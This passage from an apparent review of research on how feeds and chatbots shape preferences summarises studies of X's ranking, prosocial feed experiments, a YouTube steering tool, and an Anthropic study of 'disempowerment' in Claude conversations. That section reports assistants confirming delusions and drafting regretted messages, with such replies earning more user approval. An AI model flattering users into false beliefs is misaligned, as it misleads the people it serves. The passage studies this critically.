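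Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's list. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers also saw fewer tweets from political opponents. Giving people what they ask for can therefore make a feed more pleasant while confirming what they already believe. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one avoided most of this problem.

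The third list could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A platform with millions of posts might find civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to read.

### When a reply looks like interest

A later audit suggests how a feed can come to be out of line with its users' values. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values users said they held.

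The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those accounts' posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was slightly positive for Republicans and still clearly negative for Democrats.

Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked or reposted tended to express values they shared, but this was much less true of the posts they replied to, presumably because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post could therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and so appear increasingly interested in them.

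Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation with an experiment, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. But if it is right, the feed can move away from what users value without any change in their tastes, and measuring preference shift would not detect the problem.

### Disempowerment in real chatbot conversations

Chatbot users may also approve of replies that serve them badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

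Under this definition, people's preferences can change a great deal without disempowerment, as long as they still act on accurate beliefs and their own values. Disempowerment also doesn't require any intent by the system. Since someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, the study mainly counted cases with the potential for disempowerment. Examples include an assistant that confirms a delusion, a user who hands over moral judgments, and a user who asks for complete scripts for personal decisions. A doctor's authority over a patient creates similar potential, even if the doctor uses it well.

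Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for potential distortion of beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. The model rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of problem, but under 1% of those about software.

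These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

Some conversations contained evidence that disempowerment had happened. About 0.048% contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and sometimes acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

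Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average when users had acted against their values, presumably because many already regretted it.

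This gives some real-world support to the worry behind Williams and colleagues' simulations, that training on approval can reward harmful replies. Liang and colleagues propose collecting ratings after the outcome, but that would not help users who still hold the false belief. The data do not show that disempowerment caused the higher ratings, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

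Companies often train a preference model to predict which replies people would prefer, then use its scores as the reward instead of training directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, using an AI system to generate them, and used the model to choose the best from progressively larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering replies, they would have become more common among its choices as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed in either direction. The model did not amplify the problem, as raw ratings might have, but it did not correct it either.

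### Changing the feed in use

Field experiments can test whether a different recommender would do better. The largest recent one, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to test five alternatives to the rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. It included 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else received one of the five alternatives. Some of these moved up posts likely to appeal across political divides, one of them also moved down toxic posts, and another added reliable news.

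Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is small, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Earlier large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored chronological feeds, had found no effect on polarisation.

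The change reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

Less hostility is probably welcome, but it clearly counts as influence under a definition that includes preference shifts. Stray and colleagues intended to change how people felt, and participants agreed to the study without knowing which ranking they had. The example supports Ashton and Franklin's view that designers need to know which changes people want in themselves.

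In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead let users choose the aim. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, asks people what they want to see more of or avoid. While they watch, it asks them about uncertain cases and suggests new aims based on their behaviour. It then adds and removes videos, and trains YouTube's algorithm by simulating the behaviour of someone with those aims. Fifteen people took part for ten days. A comparison group could state aims and start the same training process, but had to remember to do so.

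Wanted videos made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% in the comparison group. Compass users refined their aims 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, where people often forgot the tool or lost track of their aims. Shirali's model supports the view that training a feed is too much work to leave to users, and these results fit that view. With Compass, software did most of that work, and people found the feed about as easy to use as the comparison group did.

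The sample is too small to show how well Compass would work for most people. Because Compass also suggests aims, a commercial version could steer users by suggesting aims that suit a sponsor. Barua and colleagues gave users control over their aims, which provides some protection, but people may accept a suggested aim as readily as a suggested video.

### Measuring change that lasts

Salvi and colleagues could attribute a choice to the chatbot's instructions because they randomly assigned each person a version. But their experiment took about 11 minutes, and Shen and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after a single conversation. The audits of Twitter and X examined real feeds at one moment, so they could not show how those feeds had affected people over the years. Earlier recommendations may also have influenced whom people follow, so even the chronological list is not a record of tastes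 unaffected by recommendations. Sharma and colleagues studied real use on a large scale, but analysed each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next.

The six-month experiment on feeds comes closest to measuring a lasting preference shift, but its final survey took place while the extension was still changing people's feeds. The reduced hostility might therefore disappear once the ordinary ranking returned. Responses also fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

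A better test would measure people's tastes away from the platform, randomly assign them to recommenders for several months, then give everyone the same feed and measure their tastes again weeks later. Remaining differences between the groups would be good evidence of lasting change. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment that gives some reason to expect lasting changes in beliefs. In that experiment, by Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

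Long studies could also test the route-advice model's assumption that people learn from experience what each suggestion is worth. Salvi's participants chose one book and never found out whether following the chatbot had been a good idea. To find out how often people come to reject every suggestion, as Carissimo and colleagues' contrarian drivers do, researchers would have to advise the same people repeatedly and let them experience the results.
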